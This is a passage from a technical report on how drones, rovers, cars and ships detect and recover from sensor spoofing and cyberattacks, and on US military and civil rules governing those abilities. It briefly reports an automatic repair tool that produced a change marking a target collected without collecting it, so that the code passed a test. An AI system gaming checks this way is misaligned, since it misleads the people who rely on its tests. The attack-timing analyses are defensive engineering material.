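| 2 | 20% | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 82% |

With all five sensor types under attack, DeLorean has no live readings left and does exactly what LQR-O does. Its advantage comes from the sensors it can still use: with one type attacked, it lengthened missions by 2.4%, compared with 14.5% for LQR-O. On three real drones and a real rover, it succeeded in every mission with up to three types attacked and in 80% of missions with all five attacked, with no crashes. But the tests assumed that there were no obstacles and that an attack reaches no further than 200 m, so a vehicle that kept moving soon moved out of range.

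The second assumption mattered a great deal. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) retested DeLorean in simulated environments that included city streets and high-rise districts, and reduced the permitted error at the destination to 5 m. DeLorean's success rate was about 46% under sudden, large attacks and 43% under stealthy ones. Of the failed recoveries under sudden attacks, 81% ended in a collision, because it steered back to the planned path without accounting for obstacles.

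SpecGuard instead trains its recovery controller to respect the limits in the mission plan. The 12 limits include staying 5 m from obstacles, within 10 m of the planned path and inside a virtual boundary called a geofence. The controller earns a larger reward the further it stays within each limit, so it learns to turn before it reaches one. When the reward was 1 for obeying a limit and 0 for breaking it, the controller broke about 25% of the limits even without an attack. With the graded reward, it broke none in 500 missions per version.

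In the comparison with DeLorean, SpecGuard succeeded in 92.1% of missions under sudden attacks and 90.4% under stealthy ones. It had no collisions under sudden attacks, even in the missions it failed. It succeeded in 90% of 20 missions on a real drone and in all 20 on a real rover. It used up to 15% more processor time. Each attack affected only one type of sensor, and software added the false values to the readings, as in the DeLorean tests.

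SpecGuard's measure is more useful to an owner whose aircraft must stay out of a forbidden zone, because a recovery that avoids a crash by crossing the zone has failed. The controller is learned, though, so the simple monitor and trusted controller should still be able to overrule it. The same research group has since developed ARMOR. *Software solutions for mitigating physical attacks against robotic autonomous vehicles* (2025), a University of British Columbia thesis, describes training ARMOR in two stages. The first takes place in simulation and uses information about the attack to speed up learning, and the second adapts the controller to the real vehicle.

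Cars face a narrower version of the problem in adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe gap to the vehicle in front. *TRACER* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strongly the car's acceleration should respond to the gap, the difference in speed and the car's own speed. If any of these three response strengths leaves the range found in normal driving, recovery starts. One neural network then estimates the true situation from the last eight readings (0.8 s), and another, trained to imitate normal driving, chooses the next speed.

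Yang and colleagues simulated six kinds of attack, each lasting 30 s, on a 300 m ring road with six vehicles. Recovery started in all ten trials of each attack. It took less than 0.1 s to start for five of the attacks, but an average of 8.7 s when the attack froze the speed reading at a value that had just been correct. As a measure of how well recovery worked, the average error in the gap between vehicles was 0.21 to 0.41 m, the lowest of seven methods for every attack.

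In two attacks, the method's error was less than 1 cm smaller than that of the best competing method. The difference was large only when the attack made the car follow a more distant vehicle, with errors of 0.21 m versus 0.77 m. When the attack froze the speed reading, one competing method had the smallest speed error, but its average gap error was 10 m. A buyer should therefore ask for the error in the gap, since that is the quantity that keeps the vehicle safe here.

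### Restarting from a protected copy

An intruder who controls the steering program can send a vehicle off course even when its position estimate is good. Restarting the computer removes the intruder only if the computer then loads a copy of the software that the intruder could not alter. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Special Publication 800-193, 2018) cover the low-level software that starts a computer. They call for protection against unauthorised changes, detection of any that occur, and recovery to a good version. Each of these functions depends on a root of trust.

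The survey aircraft could keep an approved copy of each computer's software in memory that can be written to only in the hangar. In *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning*, Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues (2024) propose a similar rule for ships, whose controllers would accept new software only in a maintenance mode and never while the ship was under way. In flight, the aircraft could then reload an approved program but could not install a new one. The protected copy needs updating whenever the fleet's software is updated, or a restart will bring back old vulnerabilities.

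Restarting in flight is possible only if the vehicle stays stable in the meantime. Zhang, Luo and colleagues give 400 times a second as a typical rate for a drone's stabilisation program, so a restart of 5 s would miss 2,000 corrections. How many it can afford to miss depends on how the vehicle is moving when control stops:

tolerable time = remaining safe bank angle ÷ roll rate

Suppose the survey aircraft is level and can recover from a bank of up to 45 degrees. If it is rolling at 10 degrees a second, it has 4.5 s to restart before it passes that limit. An intruder who commands a roll of 90 degrees a second just before the restart cuts that to 0.5 s. The restart times in this table are invented, except the last, which comes from a design described below.

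| How control returns | Time without control | Roll at 10° a second | Roll at 90° a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full restart with software checks | 5 s | 50° | 450° |
| Quick restart without checks | 0.2 s | 2° | 18° |
| Switch to a spare that is already running | 0.02 s | 0.2° | 1.8° |

The flight computer therefore needs a spare that is already running. The mission computer can take 5 s to recover because the flight computer keeps the aircraft steady. Heavier machines can go longer without control. Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues point out that a large tanker takes minutes to change direction, so a few seconds without steering may do no harm in open water.

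A computer can also restart on a schedule, without waiting for an alarm. Mertoguno and colleagues list a method called You Only Live Once (YOLO) among the ways to tolerate attacks that use this physical slack. Scheduled restarts suit intruders that nobody has detected, because malicious code that exists only in working memory disappears each time. If the computer restarts every P seconds, each restart takes r seconds and the intruder needs a seconds to break in again, then

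intruder's share of the time = (P − r − a) ÷ P, or zero if this is negative

If a computer restarts every 10 s, each restart takes 0.2 s, and an attacker needs 3 s after each restart to take over, the attacker has control 68% of the time. Restarting every 3 s reduces this to zero but makes the computer unavailable 7% of the time. An attacker who has prepared a message that takes over the computer in 0.1 s has control 90% of the time, even with restarts every 3 s.

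In the last case, the clean copy contains the same flaw as the one it replaces. The survey aircraft's radio program, for example, does not check the length of incoming messages. Suppose an attacker sends an overlong message every second and the mission computer takes 5 s to restart after each takeover. In every 6 s, the computer runs clean software for at most 1 s. The restarts stop both the attacker and the owner from using the computer. To end the cycle, the aircraft has to block the message, switch off the radio program, or run a copy that the message can't take over.

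### Deliberately different copies

The US Navy has funded research on this last option for ship controls. In 2015, the Office of Naval Research described a programme called RHIMES, which was meant to let ships keep operating through a cyberattack. RHIMES covered the small computers that run steering, engines, electric power, climate control and firefighting, according to Route Fifty's *ONR moves to protect ships' systems from cyberattacks* (2015).

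Ships and aircraft often already have several copies of a critical controller. In a design with Byzantine fault tolerance, the copies can agree on the right output even if some of them send arbitrary or contradictory values. But a message that takes over one copy takes over every identical copy. Mertoguno, Craven and colleagues (2019), in *A physics‐based strategy for cyber resilience of CPS*, present a design called BFT++ that makes the software crash quickly when someone attacks it. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery.)

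To take over a program, an attacker has to divert it from its normal path and then direct it to instructions that do what the attacker wants. BFT++ lets the first part happen and makes the second part fail:

1. Several controllers run the same program, but a special compiler arranges the instructions differently in each copy.
2. Sensor readings and commands reach the main copies at once. They reach a backup copy through a queue, one or two control cycles later.
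3. A malicious message may take over the copy for which the attacker designed it. In another copy, the same message leads to the wrong instructions, and the program almost certainly crashes.
4. The crash serves as the alarm. The system empties the queue before the message reaches the backup, and the backup takes control.
5. The other copies restart and rejoin.

Mertoguno, in *Security, Resilience and Artificial Intelligence in Cyber Physical Systems*, gives the condition for this to work:

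crash time ≤ delay of the backup ≤ tolerable time without control − recovery time

The delay must be long enough for the crash to happen before the malicious message reaches the backup too, but short enough for the backup to take over before the vehicle becomes unstable. Mertoguno's example is a controller that runs 100 times a second, like the innermost control loop of a Boeing 747, on a processor that performs a billion cycles a second. Each control cycle lasts 10 ms. Even if the attack diverts the program with only a tenth of the control cycle left, there are still a million processor cycles in which the crash can happen.

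If the delay and the recovery each take one control cycle, the vehicle has to tolerate 20 ms without correct control. Even rolling at 90 degrees a second, the survey aircraft would roll less than 2 degrees in that time. Mertoguno believes that such systems have enough inertia to tolerate one or two missed cycles. This is plausible for most vehicles but needs testing on each type.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, tested the design in a laboratory with a vacuum gripper that had to keep hold of a puck. Three controllers ran the gripper, and a queue protected the third. The gripper kept working through a simulated attack and repeated attacks, and the two unprotected controllers returned to a safe state. The test was fairly easy because the gripper loses suction gradually, so the result is good evidence for the switching mechanism but little evidence of how the design would perform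 on an aircraft in gusty wind.

The copies differ only in how the compiler arranged them. They all use the same method of calculation, so a false satellite position leads them all to the same wrong answer without crashing any of them. BFT++ also does not help against an attacker who installs malicious software through a maintenance laptop. Mertoguno's slides also describe a lighter version from Columbia University that needs no spare controllers but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

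Repeated attacks are a problem for every version, because each one forces another recovery and the machine's inertia can carry it through only a limited number. Mertoguno proposes using the crash to help identify the malicious message, which is among the few inputs that arrived just before it. A filter in front of the controllers can then learn to reject that message. The Navy has funded two such filters, one in software and one as a separate device. On the survey aircraft, such a filter would stop the overlong radio messages after the first takeover, though an attacker could get past a filter that matches too exactly by varying the message.

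### Firmware that repairs itself

Network cards, graphics processors and storage drives run their own software, called firmware, which a restart of the main program may leave untouched. They also accept one another's messages over the bus, the connection they share, without checking them. An intruder in one part could therefore survive a restart and reinfect the rest.

In January 2025, DARPA (2025) announced a programme called Red-C to address this. Researchers would add sensing to the firmware of existing components so that the components could monitor one another, detect an attack, repair the damage and block the same attack in future. The programme's slides, DARPA's *Reclaiming Bus-based Systems During Compromise (Red-C)* (2025), present this joint response as a separate line of work, with the goal of responding during the attack. DARPA notes that most detection now happens outside the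 affected system, and that monitoring only bus traffic limits which threats can be found.

A preliminary project used data from modified components to detect 99% of ransomware, which encrypts an owner's files and demands payment. Collecting the data added 6% to the components' computing load. Earlier research had shown that a storage drive could restore files for three days after an attack. DARPA gives no false-alarm rate with the 99% detection figure, and ransomware is unusually easy to notice because it rewrites many files at once. Malicious code that adds a small error to a position would leave far fewer traces.

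In 2025, the goal was to build the prototype for two high-speed connections found mainly in personal computers and servers. DARPA lists military vehicles, with their engine and steering modules, among the systems with the same weakness. But small aircraft often connect their flight sensors through simpler, slower links, so the survey aircraft's mission computer would probably benefit before its flight computer.

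Automatic repair can also break something that worked before. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Embedding Verification Awareness in Self-Repairing Systems* (2019) describes a method that identifies which critical requirements a repair might violate and estimates the risk before the repair takes place. One of its test programs controls a traveller that collects targets and checks for enemies. An automatic repair tool produced one change that deleted the check for enemies and another that simply marked a target as collected. The second change could pass a test for collected targets.

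Reloading an approved program carries much less risk of this kind because engineers have already tested it. An aircraft in flight should therefore repair its software by going back to a known version. Any newly generated code should wait for testing on the ground.

### When permissions should return

Even when the aircraft's software is sound and its position is plausible, the system still needs a rule for when the aircraft may fly beside the zone again. DeLorean leaves its recovery mode as soon as the detector stops raising alarms. This is reasonable for resuming a delivery, but under such a rule an attacker can choose when the vehicle returns to normal operation by pausing the attack.

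Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, addressed the problem of restoring permissions in autonomous weapons in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Suppose a weapon loses its datalink and satellite navigation, and its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or the weapon receives one clean position fix. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, it restores full permission as soon as a single measurement crosses its threshold. An enemy who controls the interference can then influence when the weapon may fire.

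Oktenli's rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". A permission should end as soon as a required condition fails. It should return only after evidence that lasts, that an independent source or an operator confirms, or some combination of these. The principle resembles hysteresis in a thermostat, which switches the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one so that it does not switch constantly. Oktenli does not propose one waiting time for every machine, because a short-range defence against a mass attack and a weapon near civilians need different rules. The essay instead sets out a process in four parts:

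- For each kind of action, the designers state what evidence must currently hold.
- They write separate rules for losing a permission and for regaining it.
- They tie each restored permission to the evidence that justified it, so it lapses if the sensor data, navigation solution or software version changes.
- Testers attack the recovery rule itself and plot the permissions over time during the attack.

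The same reasoning applies to the unarmed survey aircraft and its permission to fly beside the zone. Suppose a jammer transmits for 10 s, pauses for 5 s and repeats. If one clean second is enough to restore permission, the aircraft regains it four times a minute, for 4 s each time. It needs 2 s to change mode and 8 s to turn, so it would never finish one manoeuvre before the next began. If the rule requires 30 clean seconds, the aircraft never regains permission during the attack, but it must wait 30 s after the attack ends.

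| Clean time required | Permission during the attack | Wait after the attack | Pulses that would withhold permission indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 times a minute, 4 s each | 1 s | One every second |
| 3 s | 4 times a minute, 2 s each | 3 s | One every 3 s |
| 6 s | None | 6 s | One every 6 s |
| 30 s | None | 30 s | One every 30 s |

The last column shows that the longer the required wait, the less an attacker has to transmit to stop the permission from being restored. Oktenli does not discuss this drawback. Against the 30 s rule, a one-second pulse every half minute is enough, and a transmitter that is on for 2 s a minute is cheap to run and hard to locate. An attacker can also pause for 31 s, let the aircraft return to the line and start again. A waiting time of any length therefore can't solve the problem alone.

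Independent evidence helps with both difficulties. The aircraft could require 6 clean seconds and a landmark that confirms its position. A jammer or spoofer cannot change the camera's images, so the landmark is stronger evidence than another 24 s of readings from the same receiver. Because the wait is shorter, an attacker has to transmit more often. The aircraft may have to fly to a landmark first, but it can survey other lines on the way.

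The landmark is also necessary because a constant position error leaves no residual. The aircraft could count 30 seconds without an alarm, or 300, while its position estimate is wrong by 64 m. Those seconds should count as clean only if the position is right, and an absence of alarms does not establish that.

Oktenli considers the objection that an enemy who knows about such a rule will jam continuously to create a safe area. The reply follows the same principle as the survey aircraft's mode table, that a machine should lose only the permissions that depend on the failed evidence. A weapon that may not attack could still navigate, track a target or relay data. This reply is convincing for machines that have something else useful to do, but less so for a commander whose only defence against an incoming attack has just lost permission to fire. This is presumably why Oktenli lets the recovery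 rule depend on the mission.

A 30 s wait after each false alarm is negligible when there is one every 31 hours. With the misaligned camera and the most sensitive detector setting, false alarms come about every six minutes, and the waits would take up about 8% of the flying time.

For the survey aircraft, the rules might look like this:

| Permission | Evidence for its return | Who restores it |
|---|---|---|
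| Survey lines at least 300 m from the zone | 30 s without an alarm | The flight computer |
| Survey lines closer to the zone | 6 s without an alarm and a landmark, renewed every 50 s | The flight computer, or the operator if an attack is likely |
| Accept changes to the plan | A new authenticated connection | The flight computer |
| Use routes from the mission computer | A restart from the protected copy and a passed software check | The operator |
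| Any flight after an alteration to the flight computer | An inspection on the ground | The owner's maintenance staff |

Renewing the permission every 50 s ties it to its evidence, as Oktenli proposes. The permission should also lapse if the aircraft switches to its spare receiver or restarts its navigation software, because the landmark check confirmed a position from a different source.

A buyer can also measure whether Oktenli's fourth step works. A tester can run the 10 s and 5 s pattern, vary both times, and record when the permission ends and returns. If the survey aircraft's permission returns four times a minute, the rule has failed, even if the aircraft never crossed the boundary during the test.

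### Confirming control and staying out of service

Some permissions depend on an operator, who first needs to know whether the aircraft is really under control. An intruder can fake a normal status report, so the operator should do the following:

1. Set up a new connection with keys that the intruder could not have copied.
2. Request fresh attestation evidence from the aircraft's computers.
3. Order a small, harmless manoeuvre chosen at random, such as a turn of 20 degrees to the left.
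4. Confirm the turn by radar or a ground camera, without using the aircraft's own reports.
5. Restore one permission at a time, starting with the least dangerous.

Choosing the manoeuvres at random protects against replayed recordings. If the operator picks from eight manoeuvres, a recording has a one in eight chance of matching the first and a one in 512 chance of matching three in a row. An intruder who can read the commands could fake a matching report every time, so the operator also needs an outside view of the aircraft. An intruder can also let the aircraft follow the operator's commands and interfere later. A correct manoeuvre therefore shows that the operator's commands reach the controls, but only the software checks can give evidence that no one else's commands do.

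The operator's attention is also limited. A fleet of 100 aircraft with 25 false alarms a day would need 25 of these confirmations a day, which is manageable. But if a pulsed attack caused ten aircraft to each send four requests a minute, the operator would have only 1.5 s per request. The aircraft should therefore ask for confirmation only after the automatic conditions have held for the required time.

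After landing, an aircraft should stay on the ground for inspection if its root of trust may be compromised. It should also stay there if an alteration reappears after a restart from the protected copy, which suggests that the intruder is somewhere the restart doesn't reach, such as another component's firmware. Other reasons to keep it grounded are a missing log, an unexplained position error revealed by a landmark, or an automatic repair that changed code that affects safety.

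An alarm alone should not ground an aircraft for inspection. If each inspection took two hours, the 25 daily false alarms would require 50 hours of work a day, and an attacker could ground the whole fleet with a few minutes of spoofing. When the log shows that spoofing affected only the receiver, and the software checks and landmarks agree, the aircraft can fly again after a short review. When maintenance staff confirm that an intruder altered the flight computer, they should find out how the intruder got in before they reload the software, because the same flaw would let the intruder back in on the next flight.

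## What acquisition rules require and what they leave out

Landmark checks, spare computers and protected copies of software cost money. If buyers compare only price, range and image quality, a supplier has little reason to include them unless a rule or contract requires them. Several US Department of Defense documents cover detecting, surviving and recovering from faults and attacks, but they differ greatly in how binding they are.

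A requirement obliges a programme to build an ability into the system, ideally to a stated level. A duty to test obliges testers to measure the ability, even if nobody has stated a level, and advice is not binding. Suppose testers spoof the survey aircraft at 2 m/s and it raises an alarm after 60 s, when it is already inside the forbidden zone. If the contract sets a limit of 40 s, the aircraft fails and the supplier has to fix it. If no document sets a limit, the testers report 60 s and the programme manager decides whether that is good enough.

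Acquisition requirements therefore partly cover self-diagnosis, safe degradation and recovery. The department's rules cover testing for most of these capabilities, but they require suppliers to build much less, and they leave each programme to set the time limits.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It binds the whole department, including the armed services, but excludes unarmed platforms, so it would cover the survey aircraft only if it were armed.

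The directive defines failure broadly, as any actual or perceived loss of intended function. The cause may be a malfunction, a coding error, a cyberattack, a tampered supply chain, jamming or spoofing, so a designer who plans only for breakdowns does not comply. But the duty to minimise failures is narrower. It means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. A weapon that loses its way and crashes in an empty field has failed under the definition, but the duty is mainly about failures that cause unintended attacks.

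One provision of the directive does require a fallback. If an autonomous weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, it must end the attack or get further operator input before continuing. The weapon can comply only if it can detect that it is about to exceed a limit, and a spoofed weapon may be unable to do so. The rule therefore depends on self-diagnosis, which the directive does not separately require. The rule also does not cover what the weapon should do after it ends an attack, or what evidence it needs before it starts another.

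The Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI come closer to requiring self-diagnosis, and the directive applies them to weapons. The "governable" principle requires designers to give AI the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to give people the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. However, the department's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems acknowledges that the principles have no established standards for implementation or testing.

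Directive 3000.09 contains no minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of those thresholds, and of concrete, testable requirements for the parts of a weapon that contain no AI.

It is more specific about updates. When an update adds or changes an operating state, the department's director of operational testing can order tests of that state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole weapon. If the survey aircraft were armed, its mode table would come under this provision, and adding a row after delivery could be expensive. The expense is a good reason to settle the table early, but it also discourages the owner from fixing mistakes in the table later.

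Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, except in a few categories such as supervised defences against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. The duty to end an attack that exceeds its limits still applies after a waiver, but no senior official has to confirm that the weapon complies.

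CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed the continuing disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text seems to still be in force.

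### What became of the Cyber Survivability Endorsement

The Department of Defense had a way to set requirements for handling cyberattacks before a system was designed. Pitcher and Andress (2021), in *Cyber Survivability for Future and Legacy DoD Weapon Systems*, trace it to 2015, when the deputy secretary told the Joint Staff, the staff that serves the country's most senior officers, to develop a key performance parameter for cybersecurity. This is a level of performance so important that missing it can call a whole programme into question.

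The result was the Cyber Survivability Endorsement, a Joint Staff review of whether a programme's requirements documents dealt adequately with cyberattack. It was part of a broader parameter for system survivability. The Joint Staff's *Cyber Survivability Endorsement Implementation Guide*, first published in January 2017, records reviews of more than 340 documents.

The endorsement uses ten attributes. The first six concern prevention, such as controlling access and protecting critical functions. The seventh is to monitor the system against a baseline and detect anomalies, the ninth is to recover its capabilities, and the tenth is to keep its protection adequate as threats change. In earlier versions, the eighth was to manage the system's performance after a cyber event had degraded it, which is close to graceful degradation. It is now called "Enable Cyber Defense", which no longer mentions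 degraded performance, though a programme may still plan for it under that heading.

The attributes do not specify numerical values. Pitcher (2023), in *DoD’s Cyber Survivability Endorsement*, describes the aim as setting minimum performance requirements for each system based on the threats it faces. The survey aircraft's sponsor would have had to work out the 40 s limit and write it down, and the Joint Staff could have objected if the document contained no limit. The endorsement covers only cyber events, so a gyroscope that drifts with heat would need a separate requirement.

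The review was part of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), through which a council of senior officers approved what the services wanted to buy. On 20 August 2025, the department, called the Department of War in its recent documents, ordered the abolition of JCIDS. In its memo, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, it told the council to stop approving the services' own requirements documents immediately, as far as the law allowed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* reports that the system was to be closed within 120 days and that the services regained the power to set requirements after 22 years. The council now ranks the main operational problems that the services share.

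The memo did not end work on the endorsement. In May 2026, a web page of the department's developmental testing office, the Department of War's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, still offered programmes help with it. But the reform took away most of the reviews that gave the endorsement its force. It still matters in three situations:

- A programme that wrote the attributes into its requirements before the reform keeps them until someone changes those requirements.
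- A service can choose to use the attributes in its own process.
- The joint council may still apply them to the few documents that the law requires it to approve.

A new programme run by one service probably has no joint obligation to use them. Its obligations depend on the service, and the services are still writing their rules. The U.S. Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026), for example, replaces JCIDS until the service finishes its permanent policy and guidebooks. A supplier who sells the same aircraft to two services may therefore face two sets of cyber requirements, or requirements from only one of the services.

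The reform also left Directive 3000.09 with an outdated reference to the JCIDS manual. The manual is one of several documents the services must follow when they design cyber survivability into autonomous weapons, and senior officials must verify that they have done so before fielding. The other documents still apply, and the directive requires testing even for a weapon that has no survivability parameter, so the reform weakened the survivability requirement more than the testing requirement.

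One general rule on building these abilities remains, the department's 2014 cybersecurity instruction, 8500.01. It calls for components that can reconfigure, defend themselves and recover with little or no human intervention "whenever possible", and that leave a record of their attempts. This describes a self-repairing machine better than anything in the newer documents, but the qualifier makes it easy for a programme manager with a tight budget to conclude that the requirement doesn't apply.

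### Duties to test

The most complete list of abilities is in the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), known as Manual 5000.103, which took effect on 25 February 2026. Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design. The manual applies to all of the department's systems, including prototypes, so it would cover an unarmed survey aircraft. Testers have to produce data on whether the system meets its requirements to:

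- prevent cyber events from disabling functions critical to the mission or to safety
- detect anomalies that such events cause
- determine the cause
- report enough facts for someone to deal with the problem
- enable that person or program to reduce the harm, during the mission and after it
- recover the critical functions

The report may go to a "non-person entity", which can be software. The survey aircraft's flight computer could therefore receive a report about the mission computer and act on it without an operator. The manual also requires tests with slow, intermittent or disconnected links, since these are the conditions in which an autonomous system most needs to manage alone. Test teams must be independent of the developers and must test the system before any decision to authorise it for use.

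The manual's main weakness for this purpose is that it relies on requirements having been specified. Testers verify "specified" performance requirements for preventing, detecting, containing and recovering from attacks within the time the mission allows, but if nobody specified a time, the test has no pass mark. The abolished reviews were one of the places where somebody might have noticed the omission.

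Its scope also means a test team could reasonably leave satellite spoofing of the survey aircraft out of a cyber test, because spoofing arrives by radio and can be treated as electronic warfare. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), or Manual 5000.99, lists both cyber and electromagnetic threats alongside physical weapons and requires testing against combinations of them. A test that jams the datalink and then starts spoofing, the sequence that would have defeated the old spacecraft assumptions, fits well under this manual.

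Testers who follow Manual 5000.99 gather data on how well a system avoids attack, how well its users limit the effects, and how well the system and its users recover during and after the mission. They often assess the machine and the people around it as one unit, for example when judging whether users, maintainers, defenders and "relevant systems" can detect, identify and respond to a threat. That makes sense for a crewed ship, but an uncrewed aircraft could get a good result because an alert operator noticed the spoofing in the test, and then meet the same attack when its datalink is down. The test plan needs to separate the aircraft's actions from the operator's.

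*Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to use simulation to explore failures and degraded states that would be too dangerous to create in flight. Testers must also enable timely detection of data drift, a change in the inputs a learned component receives, as happens when the survey camera first flies over snow. Live-fire tests must include attempts to deceive the AI and to poison its data.

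The provision closest to graceful degradation covers systems already in service. Test organisations must support the monitoring and governance of these systems, "such as" automatic alerts, automatic disengagement and the ability to return to earlier software or "safer modes". The duty falls on the testers and safer modes are only an example, so the passage does not require a programme to give its aircraft a safer mode.

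Manual 5000.101 also excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types of AI until test procedures for them mature. It would not cover SpecGuard's recovery controller, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and it probably would not cover the vision-language-action models that now control many research robots. The other two manuals still apply to these controllers and models as parts of a larger system, but the manual written for AI excludes some of the AI that most needs a fallback.

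If the department bought the survey aircraft, the three manuals would therefore require tests of most of its abilities to detect, limit and recover from an attack, but no department-wide rule would clearly require the supplier to build those abilities to any particular level.

The Department of Defense's guidebook explicitly addresses self-diagnosis, but it "is not a directive". It recommends methods such as runtime assurance, adversarial testing and failure path testing for vulnerable or unsafe systems. It also reports that few proven techniques exist for testing self-diagnosis. Manual 5000.103, which took effect five months later, nevertheless requires testers to evaluate whether a system can determine the cause of an anomaly. The guidebook also reports that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable, so testers may have nothing they can measure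 even when a programme specifies an ability.

### What happens between the rule and the contract

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined five weapon programmes in its March 2021 report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*. Three had no cybersecurity requirements in their contracts at award. GAO also found contracts that did not specify criteria for accepting the work or how the government would verify it. Only the Air Force had service-wide guidance on putting cybersecurity requirements into contracts, and GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps develop similar guidance.

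Five programmes are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, but they show that a requirement in the document the military approves can be missing from the contract the supplier signs. The endorsement covered only the first document, so even a programme with a perfect endorsement could have bought a system whose supplier had no contractual obligation to provide for recovery.

In June 2023, GAO reported that the Defense Department had no department-wide guidance for buying AI, which suggests that the problem is wider than cybersecurity. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a staff cut from 94 people to 46 at the Pentagon's operational test office, which issued Manuals 5000.99 and 5000.101. The duties in the manuals remain, and the services' own test organisations carry out most of the tests, but the office has much less capacity to check whether programmes took those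 duties seriously.

The most detailed attempt to turn principles for autonomous systems into requirements also dates from 2021. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study by Stumborg, Roh and Rosen for the research organisation CNA, lists 565 questions about the risks of giving decisions to a machine, sorted into 13 groups. Some are about whether the system degrades gracefully and whether people can regain control of it. The study proposes a mandatory performance parameter that would require a programme to address such risks before it could proceed.

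A list of 565 questions is useful for finding what a programme has overlooked, but it is far too long to use as a specification. Most programmes would need to choose the few dozen that concern serious harm. The proposed parameter would have required someone to make that choice. But it depended on a joint process that could impose parameters on the services, and the 2025 reform removed most of that process. Anyone reviving the proposal now would have to persuade each service separately or get it into law.

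### Civil rules that already bind

Some rules for civilian machines are more specific. UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new types of road vehicle in the countries that apply it, and it has covered all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. The manufacturer must include measures that detect and prevent attacks on the vehicle, help the manufacturer monitor for threats, and provide data for investigating attacks. These are design requirements, unlike the US testing requirements. But the regulation does not prescribe what a car should do in the seconds after it detects an attack.

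UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, does cover those seconds, mainly for failures. The system must check itself continuously. When it reaches a limit, it asks the driver to take over, and if the driver does not respond, it performs a minimum risk manoeuvre. In most cases it must give the driver at least 10 s to respond before starting the manoeuvre. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 167 m in that time. During the manoeuvre, the system brings the car to a stop, normally without braking harder than 4 m/s², and switches on the hazard lights.

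The regulation also says that after a minimum risk manoeuvre, the driver can reactivate the system only after switching the vehicle off and starting it again. This is a simple version of Oktenli's principle of recovering deliberately, and it was binding years before the essay appeared. Such a precise rule is practical because the system has one job on one kind of road, a person is in the driving seat, and stopping is usually acceptable. The rule would work badly for the survey aircraft, which cannot stop in the air and has nobody on board to restart it.

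The EU Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, covers products such as warehouse robots but not aircraft. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and hardware or software faults must not lead to a hazard either. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its safety-related software, whether legitimate or not. The regulation leaves the methods for meeting these requirements to manufacturers and technical standards.

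Ships have no equivalent yet. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) planned to introduce its code for autonomous ships as voluntary guidance in 2026, followed by a mandatory version in January 2032. The code includes the idea of a fallback state for a ship that can no longer operate within its planned limits. Until the mandatory version takes effect, an owner's obligations depend mainly on the ship's country of registration and its insurer.

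### Whether the rules should be more specific

The US reform had a reasonable motive. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, military leaders and outside observers had long criticised JCIDS as overburdened and bureaucratic. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025) found that former officials and experts mostly favoured ending it. William Greenwalt, a former deputy under secretary, expected the change to reduce bureaucracy and the number of approved memos that nobody used. A new mandatory parameter for every autonomous system could easily produce more such memos. It would also delay equipment that soldiers may need soon, and delays can lead to deaths and added expense.

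A detailed rule can also be wrong. The survey aircraft's 40 s limit would be far too long for a drone that flies between buildings and needlessly strict for a tanker in open water. If a rule limited detection time but not false alarms, a supplier could comply with a detector that raised a false alarm every few minutes. Technology also changes faster than the rules. Manual 5000.101 excludes reinforcement learning, so it was already out of date on that subject when it took effect.

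These objections apply mainly to rules that fix a number or a technique. A rule could instead require every programme to set its own requirements: how soon the system must detect a problem, how often it may raise a false alarm, which functions it gives up first, and what evidence it needs before it resumes them. Such a rule would not date quickly, because it names no technology, and it would add little work, because engineers need the same information to design the system. Testers who follow Manual 5000.103 are also expected to have specified requirements, and this rule would supply them.

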